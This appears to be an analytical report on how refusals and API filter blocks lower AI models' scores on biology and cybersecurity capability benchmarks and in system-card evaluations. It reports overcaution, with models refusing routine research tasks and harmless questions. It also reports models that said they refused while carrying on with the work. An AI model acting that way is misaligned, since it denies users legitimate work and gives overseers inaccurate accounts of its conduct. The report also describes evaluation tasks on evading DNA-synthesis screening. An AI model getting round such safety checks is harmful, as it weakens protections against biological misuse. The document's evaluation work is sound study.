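The refusal-corrected score on HPCT isn't good evidence either. Opus 4 answered fewer than ten of the 100 questions per run, which leaves a margin of error of about 30 points or more either way. Repeated runs would help much only if Opus 4 answered different questions each time, so that its answers covered more of the test. SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refuse more than 25% of a test, and adds a warning sign when the rate exceeds 90%.

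GPT-5.4 answered about 65 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points. That is still too wide to establish that it had more knowledge than GPT-5.5 of the pathogens in HPCT. SecureBio reports a much smaller margin, 0.2 points, for GPT-5.5's score, but this can only describe variation between runs, because the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 4.8 points with 100 questions and 65% accuracy.

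It is also unclear which way Opus 4's refusals biased its corrected score on HPCT. The model presumably answered the least hazardous questions, and if those were also the easiest, the corrected score of 64.7% or more is too high. But if it recognised a danger only after working out the answer, it refused mainly questions it could solve, and the corrected score is too low.

Opus 4's results on MBCT don't fit easily with either explanation. It refused more than half of the questions, although they cover routine methods that hardly call for caution. Something fairly superficial, such as the mention of a virus, may have triggered many of these refusals. If so, the refused questions may have been about as hard as the others, which would make the 28-point estimate for MBCT more believable than the 58-point estimate for HPCT.

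Filters could also explain refusals of harmless questions. Anthropic had switched on stricter protections for Opus 4, and SecureBio's MBCT and HPCT refusal rates do not separate filter blocks from the model's own refusals. The effect on scores is the same, because blocked and refused questions both score zero.

### Refusals that depend on the answer

The refusal-corrected score works best when refusals are spread more or less at random across questions. Refusals were clearly not random in the data from *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a program that screens gene-editing plans for hazards. To find out whether language models could do part of that work, Ali and colleagues showed them 200 protein sequences and asked them to allow each one, flag it for review, or block it. Half of the sequences were toxin proxies, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins,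 and the other half were benign.

Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 57 of the 100 toxin proxies and 37 of the 100 benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 71 and 18, so it was about four times as likely to refuse when the right answer was "hazardous". The test allowed models to abstain, so some of these refusals may reflect uncertainty rather than concern about safety.

The models' apparent performance depends heavily on the scoring rule. Opus judged 29 toxin proxies and caught 11, while Sonnet judged 43 and caught 2.

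| How to count a refusal | Toxin proxies caught by Opus 4.8 | Toxin proxies caught by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As a miss | 11% | 2% |
| Left out | 38% | 5% |
| As a catch | 82% | 59% |

Counting a refusal as a detected hazard makes some sense for a safety screen, where an unanswered question could stop the order. But the same rule turns refusals of benign sequences into false alarms, at a rate of 18% for Opus and 37% for Sonnet. Ali and colleagues argue that the rule picks up a real signal, because refusals are related to hazard, but doesn't show that the model assessed the sequence. A test of knowledge should not count a refusal as a correct answer.

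Leaving refusals out can also inflate a score that combines toxin proxies and benign sequences. Opus judged 111 of the 200 sequences and got 93 right, for a refusal-corrected score of 84%. Of those 111, 82 were benign, and it correctly allowed all of them. It had refused most of the toxin proxies, and was right on only 38% of those it judged. If it had judged all 200 sequences with the same accuracy within each group, it would have scored 69%.

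The ordinary correction thus overstates Opus's score by 15 points. Its raw score was 46.5%, so refusals lowered it by about 22 points, rather than the 37 calculated from the ordinary correction. For Sonnet, the ordinary correction gives 61%, while correcting each group separately gives 52%. Evaluators can make this adjustment on any benchmark whose results record refusals by type of question. It still assumes that refused questions are as hard as others of the same type.

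Ali and colleagues also ran a larger test with 844 sequences, which included the original 200. It produced the same pattern with different rates:

| Model | Toxin proxies refused (of 482) | Benign sequences refused (of 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 399 (83%) | 136 (38%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 368 (76%) | 24 (7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet refused an even larger share of toxin proxies in this test than in the smaller one, while Opus refused a smaller share of benign sequences. Differences in the mix of proteins may explain much of that. Ali and colleagues also warn that these models don't always give the same verdict to a repeated query, and in the smaller test they asked about each sequence only once.

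In the larger test, Sonnet refused heavily, but this lowered its score very little. It refused 399 of the 482 toxin proxies and caught two of the 83 it judged, or 2.4%. At that accuracy, it would have caught about ten more if it had judged the rest, raising its score on the toxin proxies by two points. Claude Opus 4 refused a similarly large share of HPCT but may have lost more than 58 points, because it did well on the questions it answered.

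Haiku allowed all 482 toxin proxies, so it scored zero on them. Sonnet scored 0.4% with refusals counted as misses. The scores are nearly the same, but Haiku's is much better evidence of a missing ability, because Haiku gave a verdict and a reason every time. It often described the toxins as defensins or antimicrobial peptides. Many of the toxins do have a similar folded shape, so these descriptions had a real structural basis, but Haiku's conclusion about safety was wrong.

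Ali and colleagues counted missing responses separately from refusals, which made a large difference for one model in the smaller test. They captured no response from DeepSeek-v4-flash for 65 of the 200 sequences. Counting these as refusals would have given the model a refusal rate of 32.5%, although all 135 responses they did capture contained a verdict.

Their categories do not include one for filter blocks. In an earlier measurement, the provider's usage-policy filter blocked the requests to Opus, so Ali and colleagues could not score them. Some refusals in the later counts may therefore not have come from the model itself.

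### Scores published without refusal rates

Many published scores come with no refusal rate, and sometimes even a very low rate could change the ranking. Reflection did not classify refusals on MBCT, VCT or HPCT. On HPCT, Beam came first of the 13 models, with 183 of 300 responses correct (61%). GLM-5.2 had 182, and three other models had 180 each. If Beam refused no questions and GLM-5.2 refused two that it could have answered correctly, GLM-5.2 would have come first without those refusals.

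Beam may also have lost points to refusals. It refused more than most of its rivals on WCB, and its lead on HPCT could be larger than it looks. On MBCT it came eighth with 48.5%, 3.3 points behind Inkling 1T. A refusal rate of 6.4% would explain that gap if Inkling 1T refused nothing and Beam would have been as accurate on the questions it refused as on those it answered. The published scores don't show whether Beam's refusal rate was close to that.

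For the chemistry questions in WMDP, Reflection compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, as Li and colleagues did, so no model could refuse. Refusals therefore can't explain why Beam scored 62.4%, towards the lower end of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Models can refuse when they write out their answers, and gpt-oss-120b had a refusal rate of 1.7% in Meta's test. Evaluators who compare WMDP scores from different reports need to check which method each report used.

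In *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio summarises results on its four knowledge benchmarks with OpenAI's filters off. Sol set new records on VCT, MBCT and WCB, scoring about 54%, 60% and 68% without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The summary includes no refusal rates for these tests. Sol still refused some of SecureBio's longer tasks outright with the filters off, so its refusal rates on the benchmarks may not have been zero.

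Sol set a record on every benchmark except HPCT. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had earlier achieved the highest refusal-corrected scores on HPCT while refusing much of the test. If SecureBio kept those scores in the comparison, Sol may have fallen short of a record based on fewer than ten answers per run. Alternatively, Sol may have had less of the tested knowledge than GPT-5.4. Each model's refusal rate and score would help show which explanation is right, and scores on the questions that all the models answered would help more.

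A missing refusal rate also makes it harder to follow a model's progress over time. SecureBio reports that Sol scored 68% on WCB, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that the older model scored about 59%. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April. That version would have scored 58.1% even if every refusal had been counted as correct, so refusals alone probably don't explain the difference. Changes to the model before release or to the test set-up may have contributed.

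There is much less evidence on chemistry and cybersecurity than on biology. The counts for these two subjects come from Meta's WMDP results, which cover only multiple-choice questions and four open-weight models. The highest refusal rate among these models was 1.7% for chemistry and 0.45% for cybersecurity. Applying these rates to closed models would be risky because, in biology, gpt-oss-120b refused no questions on MBCT or HPCT, while Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on one and more than 90% on the other.

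## Refusals recorded on multi-step tasks

In a multi-step task, a language model works as an agent. It runs code, searches the web or operates other software, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It can refuse at any step, whereas a model answering a single question has only one opportunity to refuse. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that a single refusal can make the whole task fail. If a model had a 2% chance of refusing at each step, and any refusal ended the run, refusals would end 45% of its 30-step runs.

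*Defensive Refusal Bias* notes that an agent working alone can't reword a refused request as a person can, unless its harness intervenes. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and some harnesses automatically prompt a model to continue when it stops.

Some refusals don't end the run. The model may have saved a working answer before refusing, or it may say that it can't help and then do much of the task anyway. Many multi-step tasks also award partial credit. A run with a refusal can therefore earn points, so *c* in the score deflation formula, r(b − c), may be well above zero.

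### ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench, a set of three biology tasks from SecureBio, has some of the highest refusal rates on record. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on it in *ABC-Bench*. In Fragment Design, an agent must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory can order and join. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent could get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent must write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Biologists who could program had up to five hours for each task and averaged 33%, 22% and 20% respectively.

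Each task has up to ten variants, and Liu and colleagues ran each task ten times per model. They left refusals out of the scores. The raw scores below are calculated on the assumption that refusals earned no points.

| Model on Fragment Design | Refusal rate | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Estimated deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 42% | 100% | 58 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 34% | 71% | 37 points |
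| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 66% | 91% | 25 points |

Opus 4.6 got full marks whenever it didn't refuse, but its raw score was well below the 75% scored by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that refused only 1% of the time. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6 had raw scores about the same as the human average. Refusals clearly explain these low raw scores.

The correction is also easier to trust here than on most question sets, because the variants of a task differ only in details such as the DNA sequence, so the ones a model refused were probably about as hard as the ones it attempted. GPT-5.4 was the only model that refused the robot task. It did so 10% of the time, which lowered its score by about seven points.

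On Screening Evasion, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time and Opus 4 refused 90% of the time, even though Liu and colleagues had worded the task to hide its purpose. For a model that always refuses, the raw score is 0%, the upper bound is 100% and no refusal-corrected score exists. Liu and colleagues write that all the models they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but four of the eight have no published score on this one. The four models that rarely or never refused scored between 39% and 78%. The other four might have scored in that range too, but these results don't show whether they would have. OpenAI has since given SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the next section covers its result on this task.

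SecureBio also ran ABC-Bench on the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filters off. It fully or partly refused 23% of its attempts at Screening Evasion, compared with 100% for GPT-5.4. The decrease may be partly because the filters were off, since Liu and colleagues count filter blocks as refusals.

When the GPT-5.5 version refused, it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio counts every refusal as zero in its score for all attempts, which lowers the score by at most 23 points. Some of that loss comes from the scoring rule, not from anything the model withheld.

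### Refusals that still earn credit

Refusals that contain answers affected the results even more on ABLE, SecureBio's test of whether agents can use specialised biology software. ABLE follows a protein-design project that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. One task asks for a plan, and eight others cover steps such as finding a published structure, choosing a design program and ranking finished designs. SecureBio ran the GPT-5.5 version at least 20 times on each task, and it often refused on most of them.

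On at least three tasks, the raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which is possible only if refusals earned points. The difference gives a minimum for the average credit that refusals earned:

c ≥ (raw score − (1 − r)) ÷ r

A run that contains a refusal can still earn credit. If 30% of runs contain no refusal and the raw score is 45%, those runs can supply at most 30 points. The other 70% must then supply at least 15, which is an average credit of at least 21% (15 ÷ 70). On ABLE's planning task, every run contained a refusal, so all of the model's points came from such runs.

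The model earned these points in several ways. When asked to choose a design program, it said it couldn't recommend one for the stated purpose, then named several suitable programs, including a correct answer. On a task that involved preparing a file, it refused in words but kept using its tools and sometimes finished the task. On the planning task, it often searched the web and wrote an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one.

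Neither of the usual scores works well for runs that earn points but also contain a refusal. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score drops all such runs, which leaves nothing to score on the planning task. The raw score keeps the points but counts anything the model withheld as missing knowledge. It is still useful as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since the model would presumably have scored at least as high if it had withheld nothing.

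### Filter blocks during biology research

ABC-Bench and ABLE were built around possible misuse, but agents also refuse ordinary research. Wintermute and colleagues gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks with a disguised hazard, where the request looks harmless and the agent has to analyse an attached file to discover the danger. The team tested 16 combinations of model and harness and ran every task three times.

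Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the disguised hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues think the wording of the requests explains much of this difference.

Most refusals came from API filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%. That 4% understates the model's refusal rate because the blocked tasks never reached it. It refused about 7% of the tasks it received (4 of every 60).

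GPT-5.5 refused far more often when Wintermute and colleagues asked it to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. The filter again blocked 40% of routine tasks, but the model now rejected another 20%, a third of those that reached it. A model may therefore carry out work that it would reject if asked to judge it.

These rates are probably slightly too low. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no usable output, and Wintermute and colleagues counted them as not blocked. They also didn't score how well the agents did the work, so their results can't show how many points refusals take off a score.

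*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests agents on 111 tasks that involve interpreting real data about viruses, bacteria and toxins. Each task has an answer that software can check. The researchers ran 22 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. Their main score, which they call refusal-corrected, leaves refusals out of the denominator, on the grounds that a model can show ability only on tasks it attempts.

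An appendix also reports scores with refusals counted as failures, which lowers them by 7.0 points on average (range 0 to 14.0). The table gives five of the combinations.

| Model and harness | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 42% | 41% | 17% | 50% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 44% | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Opus 4.8, PI | 31% | 38% | 31% | 45% |
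| GPT-5.6 Sol, PI | 25% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, PI | 18% | 53% | 29% | 25% |

Opus 5 ranks first when refusals are excluded from scoring. When they count as failures, Grok 4.6 ranks first and Opus 4.8 drops from third to eleventh. Refusals change the ranking considerably, but wrong answers are the main reason scores are low. All five combinations gave more wrong answers than refusals, and Luna would have scored only 47% even if every refused run had been correct. Wang and colleagues traced some of the wrong answers to poor scientific judgement, such as drawing a firm conclusion from conflicting measurements or skipping a routine data-quality check.

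Their results also show that correcting for refusals can mislead. On tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, Opus 4.8 had a refusal-corrected score of 100% in the PI harness and 58% in Claude Code. When refusals were counted as failures, its scores were nearly equal, at 38% in PI and 36% in Claude Code. In PI, the model refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code, so excluding refusals widened the gap from 2 points to 42.

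The harness can also change how often a model refuses. Opus 5 refused 17% of runs in Claude Code but 9% in another harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. All refusals recorded for Anthropic's models were filter blocks, so the rates may differ because the two harnesses sent the filter different text. Some filters block a single tool call and let the agent continue. Wang and colleagues counted a block as a refusal only if it ended the run.

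### Refusals in hacking tests

Cybersecurity evaluators usually give an agent a practice target and check whether it breaks in. Published refusal rates on these tests range from zero to more than 40%, and even when the rate is high, refusals rarely account for most failures.

Refusals had almost no effect in a study of penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on separate stages of this work. The models refused six times in 648 runs at the two stages that involve writing or repairing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. They never refused at the earlier stages that the study scored.

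Yang and colleagues reran the six refused tasks and scored the new attempts. When a model refuses at random, rerunning a task is better than dropping it, because the second attempt directly measures how the model would have done (*b*).

Only 26% of the exploits the models wrote achieved their aim. Models refused at this stage in four of 324 runs, so counting those refusals as failures would have lowered the average by about one point at most. The rest of the shortfall came from failed attempts, in which models left out required inputs, misused tools or referred to files that didn't exist.

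Claude 3.7 accounted for three of those four refusals, in 36 runs, and only 11% of its exploits worked. The reruns had already removed the refusals from its score, so a limit on the length of its answers is a more likely cause of the low success rate than caution. Yang and colleagues capped Claude's replies at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, while every other model was allowed at least four times as many. Claude's short commands ran without syntax errors 90% of the time, compared with 50% for its longer scripts, as one would expect if the limit had cut some scripts off.

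*BountyBench* (2025) reports higher rates on tasks modelled on bug bounties, rewards companies pay for finding security flaws. In OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, the company's o3 model refused 14.1% of the time and its smaller o4-mini refused 11.2%. In a different harness, o3 refused only 0.37% of the time. That harness's instructions described the agent as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty, which may explain the difference.

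The Codex refusals produced no exploit, so they could have lowered o3's score by at most 14.1 points. The likely loss is much smaller if o3 failed most of the tasks it attempted. The refusals occurred across many different bounties, so it is reasonable to assume that the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest. Under that assumption, dividing the raw score by 0.859 corrects for the refusals. This raises a low score only slightly, for example from 10% to 11.6%.

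Filter blocks were much more common in *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave five agents two hours per run to break a security rule in one of 13 Android apps. The Claude agents ran with Anthropic's special access for verified security users, but Anthropic's filter still blocked them at some point in 25.0% of the available transcripts for Opus 4.8 and 42.4% for Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues found no refusals by the other three agents.

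The block was the last turn in 51 of the 66 affected runs. Eleven of the 66 succeeded anyway, because the agent had saved its exploit beforehand or kept working after the block. Each agent made 100 runs, and the published counts can be used to estimate how much the blocks lowered scores, assuming that the blocked runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest.

| Model | Blocked runs that succeeded | Other runs that succeeded | All successful runs | Estimated deflation |
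|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 42 (17%) | 19 of 58 (33%) | 26% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 24 (17%) | 19 of 76 (25%) | 23% | 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | None blocked | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None blocked | 29 of 100 (29%) | 29% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | None blocked | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16% | 0 |

Opus 5 was blocked in more than 40% of its runs but lost only about seven points, because most of its other runs failed too and some blocked runs succeeded. The correction would move it from third place to first by this measure, but its corrected rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The blocked runs may also have involved easier or harder apps than average, and five of the Claude runs have no transcript.

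Failed attempts explain much more of the low success rates than refusals do. In 317 of the 500 runs, the agent submitted a testable exploit, but it broke none of the rules that Zhang and colleagues checked. GLM-5.2 had no recorded refusals and the lowest score.

### Refusing and giving up

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a case where refusals did undermine a result. It covers 6,390 attempts by nine anonymous models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text on a practice system. A model labelled B4 refused to work on the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The harness kept prompting it to continue, and it kept replying that it couldn't comply, for about 800 messages per attempt. It usually typed these replies into the tool for submitting answers, so an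 evaluator who looked only at results would have seen a long series of wrong guesses. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

B5, a newer model from the same developer, had usage-policy warnings in 31% of its transcripts and open refusals in 10%. It still solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, matching the newest model from the other developer. Scattered refusals lower this kind of score only slightly, because a model needs just one success in ten attempts.

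Three other models made an initial attempt and then stopped. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or described what the user should do. UK AISI calls these "eventual soft refusals", but many look more like a failure to find a solution than avoidance of a dangerous request, and the two can produce very similar text.

The same ambiguity affects Meta's results on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Meta gave four open-weight models ten attempts at each challenge. On the hard ones, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% and the other three scored 12.5%. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general strategic advice without carrying it out, and suggested that these soft refusals might have contributed to the zero. Meta didn't publish a count of these refusals.

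The percentages are based on eight hard challenges. Each of the other models solved one and gpt-oss-120b solved none, a difference that could easily be chance. For soft refusals to explain it, they would have to have ruined every attempt that might have succeeded. There is little sign that refusals held gpt-oss-120b back much, since it solved 11 of the 40 challenges overall, more than any other model. Difficulty is the simpler explanation, because every model failed at least seven of the hard challenges.

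Meta used a different design for ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. When an agent failed an intermediate step, the evaluators gave it the correct result and let it try the next step. A refusal therefore makes the agent fail one step instead of the whole run, and the evaluators can still measure its ability on later steps.

Ordinary software errors can also be mistaken for refusals. Zhang and colleagues searched their transcripts for the exact wording of Anthropic's block message, because a search for "refused" also finds the common network error "connection refused". *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) withdraws an earlier draft's claim that Claude had a refusal rate of 42% in penetration tests, because the supposed refusals were errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers. In the final count of 400 runs with four models, no refusal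 persisted after a single follow-up message stating that the test was authorised.

A measure of ability should exclude those failed runs whether they were refusals or server errors, since neither shows what a model can do. Mistaking server errors for refusals matters more to anyone relying on refusals for protection, who would have credited Claude with a safeguard that didn't operate in these tests.

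## The same model with and without refusal training

A refusal-corrected score relies on a guess about *b*, the accuracy a model would have had on the questions it refused. An evaluator can instead measure *b* by running a helpful-only version of the model, which has no trained refusals, on those questions. The gap between the helpful-only and launch versions' scores on the full test estimates how much refusals lowered the launch version's score.

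The gap also includes soft refusals, which evaluators often miss when they count refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes the method behind OpenAI's safe completions, which is training based on whether a model's answer is safe rather than whether the model refused the right requests. On a test marked against a rubric, such as WCB, a safe completion can lose marks by leaving out dangerous detail. A helpful-only version of the model would supply that detail, so the lost marks are part of the gap.

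The two versions may also differ in ability. Let *a′* be the helpful-only version's accuracy on the questions that the launch version answered, and *b′* its accuracy on the questions that the launch version refused. With *r*, *a* and *c* defined as before for the launch version:

gap = r(b′ − c) + (1 − r)(a′ − a)

The first term is the deflation, with *b′* as the estimate of *b*. The second is a difference in ability unrelated to refusals. Suppose the launch version refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right, while the helpful-only version gets 10 of those 20 and 45 of the other 80 right. The scores are 48% and 55%. The gap is only 7 points because refusals lowered the launch version's score by 10 points, while the helpful-only version scored 3 points lower on the other 80 questions. Separating the two effects requires results for each question, not just the overall scores.

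Testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions where their results differ affect the gap. If, in this example, the helpful-only version correctly answers 15 questions that the launch version misses, and the reverse happens on 8, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. With a different set of 100 questions for each version, the margin would be about 14 points.

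### GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio tested the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). OpenAI's biology filters were off for both, so any difference in refusals should come from the models themselves.

The difference was largest on the DNA-screening task in ABC-Bench. The launch version refused the task outright. The helpful-only version set a record, finding a known way past a commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts, although SecureBio notes that the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. If refusals scored zero and each successful evasion earned full credit, refusing would have lowered the launch version's score by more than 50 points.

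The record may not be comparable with the scores of 39% to 78% that Liu and colleagues published for other models, because OpenAI calls the task "Advanced Screening Evasion", which may be a harder version.

SecureBio's summary gives the launch version's record scores on VCT, MBCT and WCB. OpenAI's system card gives the best scores from SecureBio's tests, apparently across both the launch and helpful-only versions. Together, these scores put an upper limit on how much the helpful-only version could have outscored the launch version, allowing for rounding.

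| Test | Launch version | Best score from either version | Largest possible lead for the helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | About 54% | 53.5% | None |
| MBCT | 60% | 60.0% | 0.5 points |
| WCB | 68% | 68.3% | 0.8 points |
| HPCT | Not given | 68.4% | Unknown |

These limits apply only if SecureBio ran the helpful-only version on the knowledge tests and OpenAI included those results. OpenAI's wording suggests this but doesn't confirm it. SecureBio refers readers to its full technical report for the complete scores. If the limits do apply and the two versions were equally capable, refusals lowered Sol's score by less than one point on each of the first three tests.

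Losses that small are plausible, since refusals did not lower the scores of the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on VCT or MBCT, and lowered its WCB score by less than three points. Scores for the same model with and without refusal training would be most useful on HPCT, where GPT-5.4 refused far more often.

Sol's results on BioTIER also suggest that it wouldn't refuse many ordinary laboratory questions. After the limited release, SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. The screening task, by contrast, is a direct request for a way around a safety check, so a model can detect the hazard from the request alone.

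In ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it, and its score is the share of the original tool's performance that it recovers. The launch version scored 82% in SecureBio's summary, and the helpful-only version scored 85% in OpenAI's card. If refusals scored zero, a refusal rate of 3.5% would explain the gap, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. Neither source gives a refusal rate for this test.

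On ABLE, the protein-design test, the launch version did at least as well as any other model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Testing the helpful-only version on those steps would show whether the model could have done them.

SecureBio's experts also held open-ended conversations with the helpful-only version of Sol. In similar conversations with GPT-5.5, they had struggled to establish how much the model knew, because it tended to refuse questions in two of the experts' own areas of virology. The helpful-only version of Sol did not have this problem, and it sometimes gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

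For cybersecurity, OpenAI's card reports outside tests of Sol by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, without separate scores for a helpful-only version. Sol scored 95% on UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, so refusals could have lowered its score by at most 5 points. On OpenAI's own set of these tasks it scored 96.7%, which limits the loss to 3.3 points. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. That score is too low to set a useful limit, and it can't show on its own whether refusals contributed to the failures.

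### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has tested helpful-only versions of its models since at least 2025, but its biology results rarely allow a comparison with the versions trained to refuse, partly because of which scores it publishes.

| Model | Versions tested on biology | Scores published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Several snapshots, some safety-trained and some helpful-only | Final version, unless noted |
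| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several snapshots | Final version with safeguards, unless noted |
| Claude Opus 5 | Several snapshots, including a helpful-only version | Highest score on each test |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes two long virology tasks in which an agent must design a workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a pathogen. On the first task, the final versions scored higher than the helpful-only ones. Opus 4 reached 0.83 in the best of five attempts, above the 0.80 that Anthropic uses as a sign of dangerous capability. Anthropic did not report the helpful-only scores.

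Refusals can't explain a lower score for the helpful-only version, unless the final version's refusals earned more credit than real answers would have. The final version may have been more capable, perhaps because it had more training, or the result may be due to chance. Either way, an evaluator who tested only the helpful-only version would have underestimated Opus 4.

The result is surprising because SecureBio found that Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT. One possible explanation is that SecureBio's requests went through API filters and Anthropic ran the virology tasks without them. In a separate test of openly harmful requests, Anthropic scored Opus 4 with and without its stricter protections. Opus 4 gave harmless responses 98.43% of the time without them and 98.76% with them, and the protections blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts.

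On the second virology task, Sonnet 4 refused one part, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model for that part. The combined score, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, was 0.635. Using the helpful-only model only for the refused part avoids most of the problem of the two versions differing in ability. But Anthropic published only the combined score, so readers can't tell how much the refusals would have lowered it. The drop could have been large, because success required getting every subtask right.

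Another test asked 33 sensitive questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, well short of the threshold of 27. Anthropic did not report a refusal rate. Refusals could have kept Opus 4 below the threshold only if, among the other 16 questions, it refused at least ten that it could have answered better than the experts.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only basic internet resources. The trial was meant to measure how much the model could help, so there was little reason to repeat it with a version that refuses. Paired scores are rare partly because developers assessing danger need the score without refusals, and would need the launch version's score only to calculate how much refusals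 lower scores.

A small number of refusals could have kept Opus 4.8 below the benchmark on the first virology task. Anthropic reports that it scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 benchmark. That score is the product of its scores for sequence design (0.88) and protocol design (0.87). A refusal rate of less than 5% in protocol design could have lowered that stage's score from 0.91 to 0.87, which would explain the whole shortfall. Anthropic doesn't report the refusal rate.

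Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 doesn't identify which version of each model produced its VCT score, which makes comparisons with earlier models harder. Opus 5 scored 59%, compared with 47% for Opus 4.8. If the 59% came from a helpful-only version and the 47% from a version with safeguards, some of the 12-point rise may reflect fewer refusals.

Choosing the highest score also biases the result slightly upward. If two versions are equally able and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the higher score will be about 0.6 points too high on average. With five versions, the bias is about 1.2 points. This bias is far too small to explain the rise on VCT, but it could matter on the first virology task, where Opus 5 scored 0.802 against the same benchmark of 0.80.

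Both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 produced working designs that evaded at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens in Anthropic's DNA-screening test. On the related ABC-Bench task, Liu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 refused every time. The newer models may be more willing to attempt such tasks, or Anthropic may have worded the task differently. Anthropic may also have tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5, which could explain that model's result. Without knowing which version was tested and how often it refused, we can't use these scores to calculate how much refusals lower scores.

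None of these three cards gives chemistry scores for the same model with and without refusal training. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical-risk tests of its own and relied partly on work by the UK and US government institutes. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, it did no dedicated chemical-weapons red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous help.

Sometimes a model refuses a task it couldn't have done anyway. Opus 5 refused to run online influence campaigns, a task outside biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but its helpful-only version also fell well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own. A low score for the launch version would have been roughly right, whereas a low score for Sol on DNA screening would have been badly wrong.

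### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, both have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A gap between their scores therefore can't come from a difference in what they learned.

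Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates similar to those of other recent Claude models, so it isn't a helpful-only model. Anthropic tested a separate helpful-only variant. If Fable, Mythos and that variant were all run on the same questions, the gap between Fable and Mythos would show how much the additional safeguards lower scores. The gap between Mythos and the helpful-only variant would show how much trained refusals lower them, provided that those two are equally able.

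Refusals could lower scores by a large amount. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, found that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long-horizon tasks and nearly all the tasks in its biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner life-science benchmarks, including bioinformatics, so Fable's refusals are little evidence of what the underlying model can do. Running Mythos 5.1 on LatchBio's tasks would directly measure how much the refusals lower Fable's scores.

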